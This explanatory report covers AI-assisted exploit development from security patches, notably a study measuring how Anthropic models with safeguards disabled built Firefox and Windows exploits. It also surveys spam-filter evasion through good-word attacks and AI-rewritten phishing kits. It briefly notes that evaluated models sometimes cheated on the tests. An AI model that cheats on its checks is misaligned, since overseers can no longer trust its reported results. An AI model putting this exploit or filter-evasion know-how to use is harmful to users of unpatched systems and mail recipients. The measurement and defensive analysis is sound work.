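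Errata Security thought the paper overstated its result. It counted five steps in making a working attack from a patch: finding the difference, finding values that trigger the flaw, building a file or network message that carries those values to the flawed function, using the malfunction to take control of the machine, and adapting the attack to different versions of the target. The paper automated only the second step, which Errata Security considered too quick to normally count as a separate step. In its experience, reaching the function was the hardest part, and gaining control could take days.

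The objection is fair about the word "exploit," which Brumley and colleagues define as any input that causes unsafe behavior, including a crash. It is less fair about some of the results. An input that reads a web server's protected files needs no further work to be an attack, and in three cases the system's inputs did take control, though only by repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to be laid out the right way. All five flaws also suited the method, because each fix added a missing check. Errata Security still wrote that for a major new flaw, chances were pretty good that somebody somewhere had a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch, but it thought that this took experts.

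### Exploits from patches in 2026

For many flaws, attackers' need for experts gave defenders time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and 16 of 25 N-days in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant took a month or more to exploit, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Their study, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, measured how much of that time Anthropic's models remove. The researchers switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with exploits.

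The first half of the study used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Each model worked in an isolated environment with a command line, a text editor and no internet access. It received the public source code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the flaw and withheld the public advisory and the restricted bug report.

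A model first had to produce a *proof of concept*, an input that crashed the old version but not the new one. This ruled out crashes from unrelated bugs. To count as a full exploit, its code then had to read a random secret from a file that the engine is supposed to prevent it from accessing, again only on the old version. Each model had three attempts per flaw at each stage.

For the second half, the researchers chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. All dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models worked from the old and new binaries, an approximate reconstruction of the old source, a list of changed functions, public debugging symbols and Microsoft's short advisory. A model had to crash a fresh Windows machine from an account with few privileges and then, for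 a full exploit, give that account complete control. A second AI model reran the attacks and looked for cheating.

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, did far better than the rest at turning crashes into exploits. The runner-up was Claude Opus 4.8:

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox crashes, of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
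| Windows crashes, of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows exploits | 0 | 8 |

Among the older models, Opus 4.5 produced only two Firefox crashes. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one Firefox exploit, and only Mythos Preview built one for Windows. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed Windows through 13 of the flaws. Mythos Preview was also more consistent than Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. When the researchers gave these three models 50 attempts at each Firefox crash, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while the other two did so on one each.

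Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in about 12 hours. On Windows, it produced its first crash after 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in computing charges. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each.

Firefox is one of the better-protected programs because it updates itself, but Mozilla's fixes were visible in its public source code for a median of 19 days before they were released. With a gap that long, an attacker who built an exploit in an hour could use it for more than two weeks before any ordinary user could install the fix.

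Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection, none of which the study tested. The Firefox tests ran on the JavaScript engine alone. Attackers usually get into a browser through that engine, but compromising it is only the first stage of breaking out of the browser. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine. The researchers did the first of Errata Security's five steps for the models by giving them the differences between the versions, and they did not test the last, adapting an exploit to varied targets. But the models did carry out the three steps in between on a laboratory machine, including reaching the flawed function and gaining control, the two that Errata Security had described as hard.

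Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), who have no stake in those models, found something similar for Linux. In *Patch-to-PoC*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the fixes for 100 Linux kernel flaws already known to be exploitable. The model could read code and run a test machine, but had no internet access. It reproduced 56 of the flaws on the first attempt, and 64 after the researchers repeatedly retried the failures. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. The model only triggered crashes, which is easier than producing exploits like Anthropic's, but the researchers inspected the 56 successes by hand and threw out cases where the model had cheated. Success rates stayed above half for flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so it wasn't simply remembering published attacks.

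Models had improved quickly. In December 2025, Dahan's AI system, built on older OpenAI models, found the right file for a Windows patch 88.6% of the time, the right function 83.9% and the correct cause of the flaw 71.4%. Using one of the system's reports to produce a crash took a few hours and needed close supervision from an experienced researcher, because the model sometimes misled him.

### Attacks after disclosure

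Laboratory exploits matter less if attackers ignore most patches. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang examined how attacks change when a flaw becomes public in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006). Patching a previously unpublished flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then died down. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, though they gradually rose again later. This is what one would expect if attackers learn about flaws from patches, since a patch for an already public flaw reveals little new and mainly protects users.

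In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş used records of files downloaded by 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The data can't separate the effect of the patch from that of the announcement, since both tend to come out together.

Attackers now start exploiting newly published flaws within a day or so. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck helped publish a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. It also set up vulnerable decoy servers in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their registration, and that the decoys recorded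 more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, all from 12 internet addresses. Figures from another security company, Rapid7, also show rapid exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

Some attackers have automated patch diffing. Google's threat analysts found an unprotected server on which an attacker ran a system called exploit_agent (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and launches it, with no person involved. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate the whole sequence.

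Attackers also have far more flaws to choose from than they did a year ago. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs, or entries in the public register of software flaws, in 2026 by November 13. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching for flaws with AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in October 2026, up from an average of around 100 a month a year earlier. Before 2026, its record for an entire year was 1,261. Only one of the October flaws was already under attack when the patch came out. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 flaws in November, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

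VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, roughly the same share as before the surge. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found a similar share in July, about 1%, among flaws discovered by AI. So most patches have not led to known attacks, even though AI can turn many of them into exploits cheaply. But a small percentage can still mean many exploited flaws, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not calculate such a percentage, partly because giving more organizations the right to register flaws has increased the number recorded. Lists of exploited flaws are also incomplete. When Baines wrote in early December, the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities included none of the OpenEMR flaws under attack in November.

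### Ways to shorten or hide the gap

The simplest response is to release and install patches faster. Mozilla controls the part of the gap before a release, and it recently moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Microsoft issues some urgent fixes outside its monthly cycle and can apply others without a restart. Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates for companies, typically gets a patch to 90% of devices in seven days and forces restarts on day 11. These schedules are fast for the industry but slow compared with an exploit that takes an hour to develop.

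Most organizations take much longer to install patches. *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (Axios, 2026) reports that the telecommunications company Verizon found that the median time to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ratings company found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Neglect is only part of the reason. Patches sometimes break things, so companies test them first, and Microsoft alone now sends security teams more than ten times as many each month as it did a year earlier. One security researcher told Axios that an attacker had built a working exploit nine hours after disclosure, before most patch approval processes would have begun.

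If only about one flaw in seventy leads to attacks, companies could try to install the patches for those flaws first, but they would need a good forecast of which flaws attackers will use. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had put 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study in its two lowest categories. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14 and a full exploit for at least one. Microsoft's ratings reflect how hard a flaw is for human experts to exploit. These results don't show that the ratings are useless, because a crash falls far short of an attack.

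In a *silent fix*, the maker repairs a flaw without announcing that the update concerns security, hoping attackers will overlook it. This worked better when someone had to read every change by hand. Attackers also don't necessarily need the patch. *AXE* (2026) describes an AI system that built a working exploit for a web application flaw, starting from a code-scanning tool's vague warnings. The maker had already fixed the flaw in the latest version without a public advisory, so users of older versions were still exposed and had no particular reason to upgrade.

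Leaving security fixes unlabeled also misleads other defenders. Ubuntu, Android and other systems based on Linux maintain their own copies of the kernel, and their developers have to carry each fix over from the main project. Pu and colleagues note that this often takes dozens of days, and that some fixes have waited more than half a year because people overlooked them. An unlabeled security fix is easier to overlook, and attackers can read the main project's changes while it waits.

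Makers can instead announce a fix but withhold the details, which gives attackers less to work with. Dahan's system failed on one Windows flaw whose advisory was vague and whose update had changed 3,791 functions in the kernel. It picked the wrong functions and rated its confidence in its answer at only 20%. But the models in Anthropic's Firefox tests had no advisory and still produced eight exploits. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public, from only a rough idea of what it was about. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw privately under an embargo while they prepare the fix, and a rumor from such a discussion may now be enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

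Brumley and colleagues also considered obscuring the patch itself by rewriting so much of the program that the real change is lost among thousands of others. This would have defeated their own system, but they doubted that it would stop tools that compare what code does instead of how it looks, and they worried about slowing programs down. Errata Security expected an arms race in which each trick would be easy to counter, and pointed out that customers already complained about late and faulty patches. Microsoft's very large updates may accidentally hide individual fixes a little, since each update now contains more changes to sort through, but it also contains more flaws for attackers to find.

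Encrypting patches addresses the unfairness of staggered downloads. In the scheme that Brumley and colleagues describe, the maker sends out an encrypted patch over several days, during which nobody can read or install it. When enough machines have a copy, the maker broadcasts a key short enough to reach everyone almost at once, so all of them can open the patch together. This is the only proposal that removes the attacker's head start without relying on the attacker being slow or inattentive.

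Sending out encrypted patches and releasing the key later has drawbacks. Everyone stays vulnerable while the encrypted copies spread, which is a poor tradeoff if someone is already exploiting the flaw. Machines that are offline when the key is released get it late. The scheme also shortens only the download. If a hospital tests each patch for a month, or an office worker puts off restarting for a week, the attacker has that long after the key is public. An open-source project would have to keep the source change secret until the key is released, and the 19-day gap at Firefox suggests that current practice is far from that. Brumley and colleagues also mention distributing patches from one user's machine to the next, which might be faster than using central servers but would also be delayed for offline machines, and may still not be fast enough.

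Xiao and colleagues see a more durable remedy in reducing the need for patches, by writing critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory-handling errors, and by adding protections that block a whole class of exploits at once. The wraparound in the small example is a flaw of this type, since it does harm only if the program then writes outside the memory it set aside. Replacing old code takes years, and some kinds of flaw would remain. One of the five cases from 2008, a web server filter that failed to account for backslashes, was a logic error that a memory-safe language would have allowed.

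### Leaving the flaw alone

If a patch shows attackers where to look, a software maker might do less harm by withholding it. That depends mostly on how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own.

Suppose that a patch leaves a machine exposed for G days on average and that attackers have an exploit from the start. If the maker does nothing, attackers discover the flaw with probability F and use it secretly for m days. Then somebody notices, the maker has to issue the patch after all, and the same gap of G days follows. Secret attacks are usually narrower than public ones, so let a be their intensity as a fraction of the public kind. Doing nothing costs F × (G + a × m) and patching costs G, so doing nothing is better only if

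F < G / (G + a × m).

Moody's 87 days and Bilge and Dumitraş's 312 days give rough values for G and m, respectively. If secret attacks are as intense as public ones, silence is the better choice only when the chance of discovery is below 22%. If they are only a hundredth as intense, which is closer to what Bilge and Dumitraş saw, silence is better at any chance up to 97%. This is an argument for leaving an obscure flaw alone, and in 2012 it might have applied to quite a few. It weakens as G shrinks, and it fails when discovery is nearly certain, because the public gap then comes anyway, in addition to the secret attacks.

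Outsiders are becoming more likely to find a given flaw. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, people who sort incoming bug reports see nearly identical reports within days of someone finding a flaw with an AI tool. If ten honest researchers find the same flaw, others have probably found it and kept quiet. Markovic reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Software makers also usually learn of a flaw because somebody outside the company found it, which is some evidence that others can find it too.

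The formula adds up harm over all machines, but the harm isn't evenly spread. A patch protects people whose software updates automatically within hours or days but exposes those who update late, many of whom have little choice. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household equipment, which may be constrained by fixed maintenance windows, promises of uninterrupted service, or firmware that only the vendor can change. The patch widens the set of people who could attack these systems from those who already knew about the flaw to anyone with a few thousand dollars and access to a capable model.

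Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describe an attack on a print-management program in late August 2026. A single operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organizations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

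## Spam filters and the senders who test them

Updating a spam filter does not provide a lasting fix the way a software patch does, because senders can reword a blocked message and try again. They have done this for more than twenty years, and filter makers have kept retraining their filters in response. Spam is therefore a good case for studying whether a defender can stay ahead simply by adapting faster than attackers learn.

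### Words as weights

The most popular spam filters of the early 2000s used a method called *naive Bayes*. They counted how often each word occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, and treated every word in a new message as a separate piece of evidence. A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail multiplied by ten the odds that the message was spam. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the filter could give each word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. It added up the weights and blocked the message if the total was above a threshold.

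*So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) gives figures from Graham's own mail filter. The word "refinance" had a spam probability of 0.9612, or odds of about 25 to 1. Its weight, the natural log of those odds, is 3.2. "Lenders" had a probability of 0.9862 and so a weight of 4.3. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and the filter blocks a message when the odds pass 9 to 1, a total weight of 2.2. A word ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, perhaps a colleague's surname, has a weight of −2.3.

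| Message | Total weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "refinance" and "lenders" | 3.2 + 4.3 = 7.5 | Blocked |
| The same with two good words | 7.5 − 4.6 = 2.9 | Blocked |
| The same with three good words | 7.5 − 6.9 = 0.6 | Delivered |

A sender can get a message past a spam filter by using fewer words that the filter scores as spam or by adding words that it scores as legitimate. Adding words leaves the sales pitch unchanged, but the sender has to know which words to add, and the filter's word weights are secret.

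### Tricks that gave spam away

Senders first tried to hide the bad words, which mostly made their mail easier to catch. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. As log-odds weights, these are 4.2 and 8.5, so the misspelling counted twice as heavily as the correct spelling. The gap would be smaller for most people, because much of Graham's mail was about spam and the correct spelling often appeared in his innocent messages. A misspelling helps only the first sender to use it, because the filter is then trained on it. Breaking up words with spaces also failed, because legitimate mail rarely contains stray letters. Some senders replaced the words with a picture of the whole advertisement, but the message still needed code to display the picture and a web address to fetch it from, and the filter had learned to treat both as signs of spam.

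John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a free filter called POPFile, was cataloguing such tricks by early 2003. The list in Graham-Cumming (2003) includes "invisible ink," in which the sender writes friendly words in white on a white background so that a filter reads them but a person doesn't see them. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) examined 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% used a trick, but the share without any was rising, and a long-popular trick, breaking up words with hidden comments in the message's formatting code, was in decline. He concluded that some spammers had realized that trickery made their messages easier to spot.

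Padding a message with random text did little better. Most words picked at random had never appeared in Graham's mail, so his filter treated them as roughly neutral. Passages from books and news articles resembled neither spam nor his correspondence. The names of his friends and the terms he used at work would have helped a spammer, but those differ for every recipient, and Graham had argued in 2002 that spammers had no way to find them out.

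### Ten thousand copies of one message

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes an experiment that Graham-Cumming had presented at a conference at MIT in 2004, in which he attacked his own spam filter. He added random words to a short spam message. When he did this blindly, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then sent 10,000 messages with random words to a single user, arranged to find out which ones arrived, and used the random words in those messages to train a second Bayesian filter. The second filter identified a small set of words that would get spam past the first.

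His feedback channel was a *web bug*, or beacon, which is a picture, sometimes too small to see, that the mail program fetches from a web server when the recipient opens the email. The sender can give each copy of the message a different picture address and then see from the requests which copies were opened. The recipient's own mail program thus gives the sender information about the filter's weights. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, described the experiment as an evil copy of POPFile defeating the good one, and was relieved that Microsoft had just changed Outlook Express to block pictures from people outside the user's address book.

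Blocking pictures is an easy fix that barely inconveniences the recipient, much like giving identical error messages for bad padding. But the fix has to cover every way a message can signal to the sender that it was opened. Some spammers used a formatting command that plays background music, pointed it at a silent recording, and put the recipient's address in the link. In 2004, Graham-Cumming's advice to companies buying a filter was "No feedback to spammers." He wanted even quarantined messages cleaned, so that a person checking the spam folder wouldn't set off a beacon. Wittel and Wu point out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that a beacon proves only that something opened the message, not that the filter let it through, so a beacon set off from the spam folder would also have misled the sender.

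The attack was impractical against individuals because, at 10,000 messages each, learning the good words of a million people would take ten billion messages. In an online discussion in February 2004, a programmer suggested an easier but weaker method, in which spammers could collect words from the web pages where they found a person's address. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried it on himself and that around 40% of the uncommon words near his address were "pure ham," meaning that his filter associated them only with legitimate mail.

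Wittel and Wu considered organizations where many people share one filter a better target, because a single list of good words then works on everybody. The sender also doesn't need beacons there, since anyone with an account behind the shared filter can send test messages to that account and check whether they reach the inbox. A free webmail service with one filter for all its users offers both advantages to anyone who signs up.

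### Guessing good words and searching for them

Wittel and Wu's study gives a baseline for judging how much testing helps, because its sender can only guess. They took a short message that two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both recognized as spam, and made 1,000 variants for each number of added words. With 100 random dictionary words added, SpamBayes accepted none of the variants as legitimate, though it was unsure about most of them. With 100 common English words, it accepted 943. Training it on the original message, without the added words, reduced this only to 735. CRM114 caught every variant in every test. Graham-Cumming notes a criticism of the SpamBayes result, that the test messages had very little header information, which real filters rely on heavily.

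In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* compared guessing and testing on a much larger scale. The data came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label some of their mail as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained two filters, naive Bayes and *maximum entropy*, on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 from the following week. Both filters add up weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes gets its weights by counting words separately, while maximum entropy uses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail.

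Lowd and Meek set the thresholds of both filters so that 10% of legitimate mail was classified as spam. They attributed part of this seemingly excessive rate to volunteers who mislabeled messages or disagreed about what spam was. A rate of 5% made the filters easier to beat, since a more lenient threshold leaves the sender less weight to cancel. At the 10% rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. But it relied much more on a few words, so an attacker could gain more by finding them. The best single good word provided 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

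For a sender who got no feedback from the filter, the best method was to add words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam. Words from old Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, where adding 112 of them got half of the blocked spam through. Against the maximum entropy filter, the Reuters words were the worst choice. It took 735 of them to get the same result, compared with 149 words from 1992 internet discussion groups. A sender who couldn't test the filter couldn't know which list to use. Adding random dictionary words hurt the sender's chances, because so much spam already contained them.

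A sender who can test begins by finding two nearly identical messages that the filter treats differently:

1. The sender starts with a legitimate message that the filter delivers and a spam message that it blocks.
2. The sender changes the legitimate message one word at a time, first removing words that aren't in the spam message and then adding words that are, and tests each version.
3. At some point the filter blocks a version. That version and the one before it differ by a single word, so both probably lie close to the threshold.
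4. The sender adds one dictionary word at a time to the version that was only just blocked. If the filter now delivers it, the added word is good.

In the example above, a message with a total weight of 2.3 is just over the threshold of 2.2, so adding any word with a weight below −0.1 gets it delivered. A message with a weight of 7.5 stays blocked whichever single good word the sender adds, so the sender learns almost nothing from testing it. Graham-Cumming's method had this weakness because he learned nothing until a random batch of words was good enough to get the whole message delivered. Finding the threshold first lets the sender test one word at a time, as the padding attack tests one byte at a time.

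A longer version of the search also ranks the good words. The sender adds a known bad word to the message that was just blocked, then checks which good words are strong enough to cancel it. These are the numbers of added words that got half of the blocked spam through:

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no testing | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| Quick search | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
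| Search for the strongest words | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

The size of the target determines whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A large provider protects many people with the same filter, so learning how that filter works is worth a lot of effort.

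### Retraining

Lowd and Meek considered several defenses and found only one that worked. A filter that looked for lists of unrelated words would fail once senders put the good words in plausible sentences. Deliberately inconsistent answers would only make senders repeat their tests, and each wrong answer would let spam through or block legitimate mail. Forcing the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights made attackers need 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

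Retraining was the defense that worked. Lowd and Meek took 5,000 of their test messages, disguised the spam among them using a list of 1,000 good words, and added the results to the training data. They duplicated these messages to give them more weight against the 500,000 old ones. Then they disguised the spam in the other 5,000 test messages and ran the filters on it. Before retraining, naive Bayes had blocked 63% less spam when the disguise used the list from the quick search, and 87% less when it used the list of the strongest words. The maximum entropy filter had blocked over 99% less with either list. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much of the disguised spam as they had originally blocked of the undisguised spam, with differences ranging from 0.15% less to 1.4% more.

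These results are impressive, but the experiment tested the retrained filters on words from the same lists they had just learned about, while a real sender would search for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed "(and hope!)" that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. Their figures make this doubtful for a sender who can test freely. The quick search takes a few thousand messages, and the sender can test many candidate words at once, so a filter that retrains every night might face a new list by the next afternoon. Retraining does make each list stop working sooner, which raises the cost per delivered message. The size of that increase depends on what a test message costs, and test messages were free in this experiment.

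Retraining also lets senders influence the filter. Graham-Cumming (2006) reports an experiment by three other researchers who put common English words into the spam that a filter learned from. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because the filter had begun to associate ordinary words with spam. Graham-Cumming himself tried a different attack on a filter that automatically retrained on every message, using its own classifications. He flooded it with spam messages that each contained one meaningless eight-letter word, which made all the real spam words weaker evidence of spam. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, so a sender would have little reason to use this attack. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered even though the attackers had written much of the new training data.

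### Anticipating the sender

Retraining always comes after the attack, so *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game in which the filter predicts the sender's best disguise before seeing it. In the simplest version, the sender can only add words, losing one unit of utility for each word and gaining 20 if the message is delivered. A rational sender therefore adds the fewest words that will get the message through, and gives up if it would take more than 20.

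When a message looks legitimate, the filter works backward to find which spam messages a sender would have disguised as that exact message, and adds up how common they are. If they are common enough, it treats the message as spam. A message deserves suspicion if it only just passes the ordinary filter and contains several words that strongly suggest legitimate mail.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 legitimate. With a moderate penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were undisguised. When the sender added the words that best disguised the spam, it missed all 481. A filter that anticipated the sender's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the sender instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating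 filter missed 164.

These results assume that the sender knows everything about the ordinary filter, always plays perfectly, and does not know that the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. A sender who tests messages would notice the change when the disguised ones stopped arriving. Dalvi and colleagues ran one simulation in which both sides kept adapting, with the sender learning from the latest filter's decisions in every round. The two sides never reached a stable state. In one round the sender stuffed spam with the best good words, and the filter learned that these words were common in spam. The sender then dropped them, and because spam no longer contained them, the filter went back to treating them as good, so the sender used them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, though in every round it did better than plain naive Bayes.

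In that simulation the filter learned only from the latest round, so it lost what it had learned from earlier rounds. Lowd and Meek kept their 500,000 older messages and added the new ones, which should slow this loss.

### Gmail and the price of a failed attempt

All these experiments concern words, which a sender can change for free. Gmail put more weight on things that cost money. Mike Hearn, who spent more than half of his roughly seven and a half years at Google on the Gmail abuse team, described the team's methods on a public mailing list after leaving. According to Hearn's *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014), Gmail used hand-written text patterns only as a last resort, partly because they were easy to dodge and partly because they caught legitimate mail. One pattern made an Italian woman's mail disappear because her name, Olivia Gradina, contains "viagra" once the space is removed.

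Gmail's main tool was *reputation*. The filter identified the internet domain a message really came from and gave that domain a score from 0 to 100, where 70 meant about 70% of its mail was legitimate. The scores were moving averages based on users' clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons and on the filter's own classifications, which counted for less. Google later gave reputations to many other features of a message, including the domains in its links.

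A reputation system has to let unknown senders through at first, because otherwise it could never learn whether their mail is wanted. Spammers can exploit this by sending as much as they can before their score drops. Google's first version calculated scores in large batches and took hours to catch up, so Google eventually replaced it with a system that recalculated them continuously. The delay matters because a spammer sending 10,000 messages a minute from a new domain would deliver 2.4 million if the score took four hours to fall, but 30,000 if it took three minutes. Hearn thought even three minutes was too slow.

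When a filter reacts quickly, spammers also learn sooner that something went wrong, but Gmail made it hard for them to work out what. Reputations spread from one feature of the mail to another. If a known bad link appeared in mail from an unknown internet address, that address got a bad reputation too, and so did links sent from a bad address. A spammer who wanted a fresh start had to change everything at once. According to Hearn, anyone who failed to vary "even one tiny aspect" of their mail lost all the links and addresses they had paid for.

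Filters become harder to evade as they use more features. A spammer who varies each of 20 details with 95% reliability gets all 20 right only 36% of the time, and doesn't know that there are 20. Senders' addresses and links were obvious features, but Hearn says that many others were secret, and that spam filters rely heavily on secrecy "because it works well." Unlike the marketplace scammer, who knew all the candidate features, a spammer facing Gmail could see a new domain, a new address and a new link all treated as spam because of a fourth feature the spammer didn't know about.

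The longest fight was over links. Graham had predicted this in 2003, when about 95% of his spam contained one. He reasoned that however a spammer words an offer, the customer still has to reach the shop. When filters began to block known links, spammers broke them up and asked readers to put them back together, which many readers couldn't or wouldn't do. Spammers then bought random domains in bulk under cheap endings such as .cc, until those endings got bad reputations and registrars cracked down. Next they used free blogging sites and link-shortening services for their good reputations. Google responded by connecting its spam filter to its own hosting services, so that a page went offline when its reputation fell. The first attempts were also too slow, and Hearn built a real-time version.

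Spammers can manipulate a reputation system based on users' reports by opening accounts and marking their own mail as "Not Spam." Google therefore had to make accounts expensive to get in bulk while keeping them free for everyone else. When it opened Gmail to the public in 2006, teams of people charged $1 per thousand to solve the puzzles meant to stop automated signups, and within months spam made up more than half of Gmail's outgoing mail. In *Abuse at scale*, a talk he gave while at Google, Hearn (2012) put the price of phone-verified accounts at $120 to $150 per thousand, which he judged too high for bulk spam to be profitable. Hotmail accounts cost $10 per thousand in 2014. If every message in Lowd and Meek's quick search used up one account, the search against naive Bayes would cost about $31 at the Hotmail price and $370 or more at the Gmail price. The spammer would have to pay again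 whenever the filter changed enough to make the resulting list useless.

On this account, speed helped Gmail under two conditions that were missing from Lowd and Meek's experiment: senders lost something with each failed attempt, and most of the features the filter used were hidden from them. If failed attempts had carried no penalty and the features had been known, a faster filter would mainly have helped spammers learn faster.

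This account relies on the memory of one insider, who had built parts of the system. Hearn had been asked how spam filtering would work if providers couldn't read their users' mail. He answered that it would hardly work at all, which gave him a reason to stress how much depended on central control and secrecy. Google made signups harder, added features and sped up its scores during the same years, so nobody can tell from his account how much the speed contributed. Part of the success also came from spammers changing tactics. Around 2010, those who could no longer profit from new accounts began breaking into existing ones, and Hearn's slides report more than 100,000 successful logins a day with stolen passwords. His team then spent over two years on that problem.

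*The War Against Spam*, a short paper written around 2007 by three Google engineers, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, says that sender reputations sometimes changed very quickly and that the source and content of a determined campaign could change by the hour. It also explains why Google didn't let users sort the spam folder by score. Sorting would have helped them find good mail that the filter had blocked by mistake, but spammers regularly tested whether their messages arrived, and a ranking would have shown them how close each one had come to getting through. Gmail still showed anyone with an account whether a message had landed in the inbox or the spam folder. Hiding even that from spammers is harder, though Facebook has tried something like it with abusive accounts.

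### Machine-written spam

Graham thought in 2003 that the only trick likely to beat word-based filters was rewriting the whole message in less spammy language. That was too much work for most spammers, and their software couldn't do it for them because, he wrote, "it would take AI to do that."

Spammers now routinely use AI to write their messages. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that, among malicious emails the security company had detected, AI-written messages were more formal than human ones and had fewer grammatical errors. Some were reworded versions of the same message, and Barracuda thinks attackers were comparing them to see which got past filters and drew more clicks. Because the sample includes only mail that Barracuda caught, it shows how common AI-written spam has become, but not how much of it gets through. Claims Journal's *Scammers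 Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) covers Google's lawsuit against a suspected Chinese cybercrime operation.

By November 2026, criminals could buy a product that works like Graham-Cumming's experiment. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit for *phishing*, or tricking people into giving up passwords and money. The kit tests each message against spam filters and has a chatbot rewrite any that fail until they pass. It also removes patterns typical of machine writing. Buyers run it on their own servers.

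The filters have changed too. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier findings that filters based on keywords and sender reputation do much worse when a language model has rephrased the message. Its tests used language models as the filter, on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 machine-written variants. Two models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were good at recognizing phishing without special training but had trouble telling ordinary spam from legitimate mail, a distinction that is partly a matter of taste, as it was for the Hotmail volunteers. The models' answers also depended on whether they saw technical details such as the sender's address.

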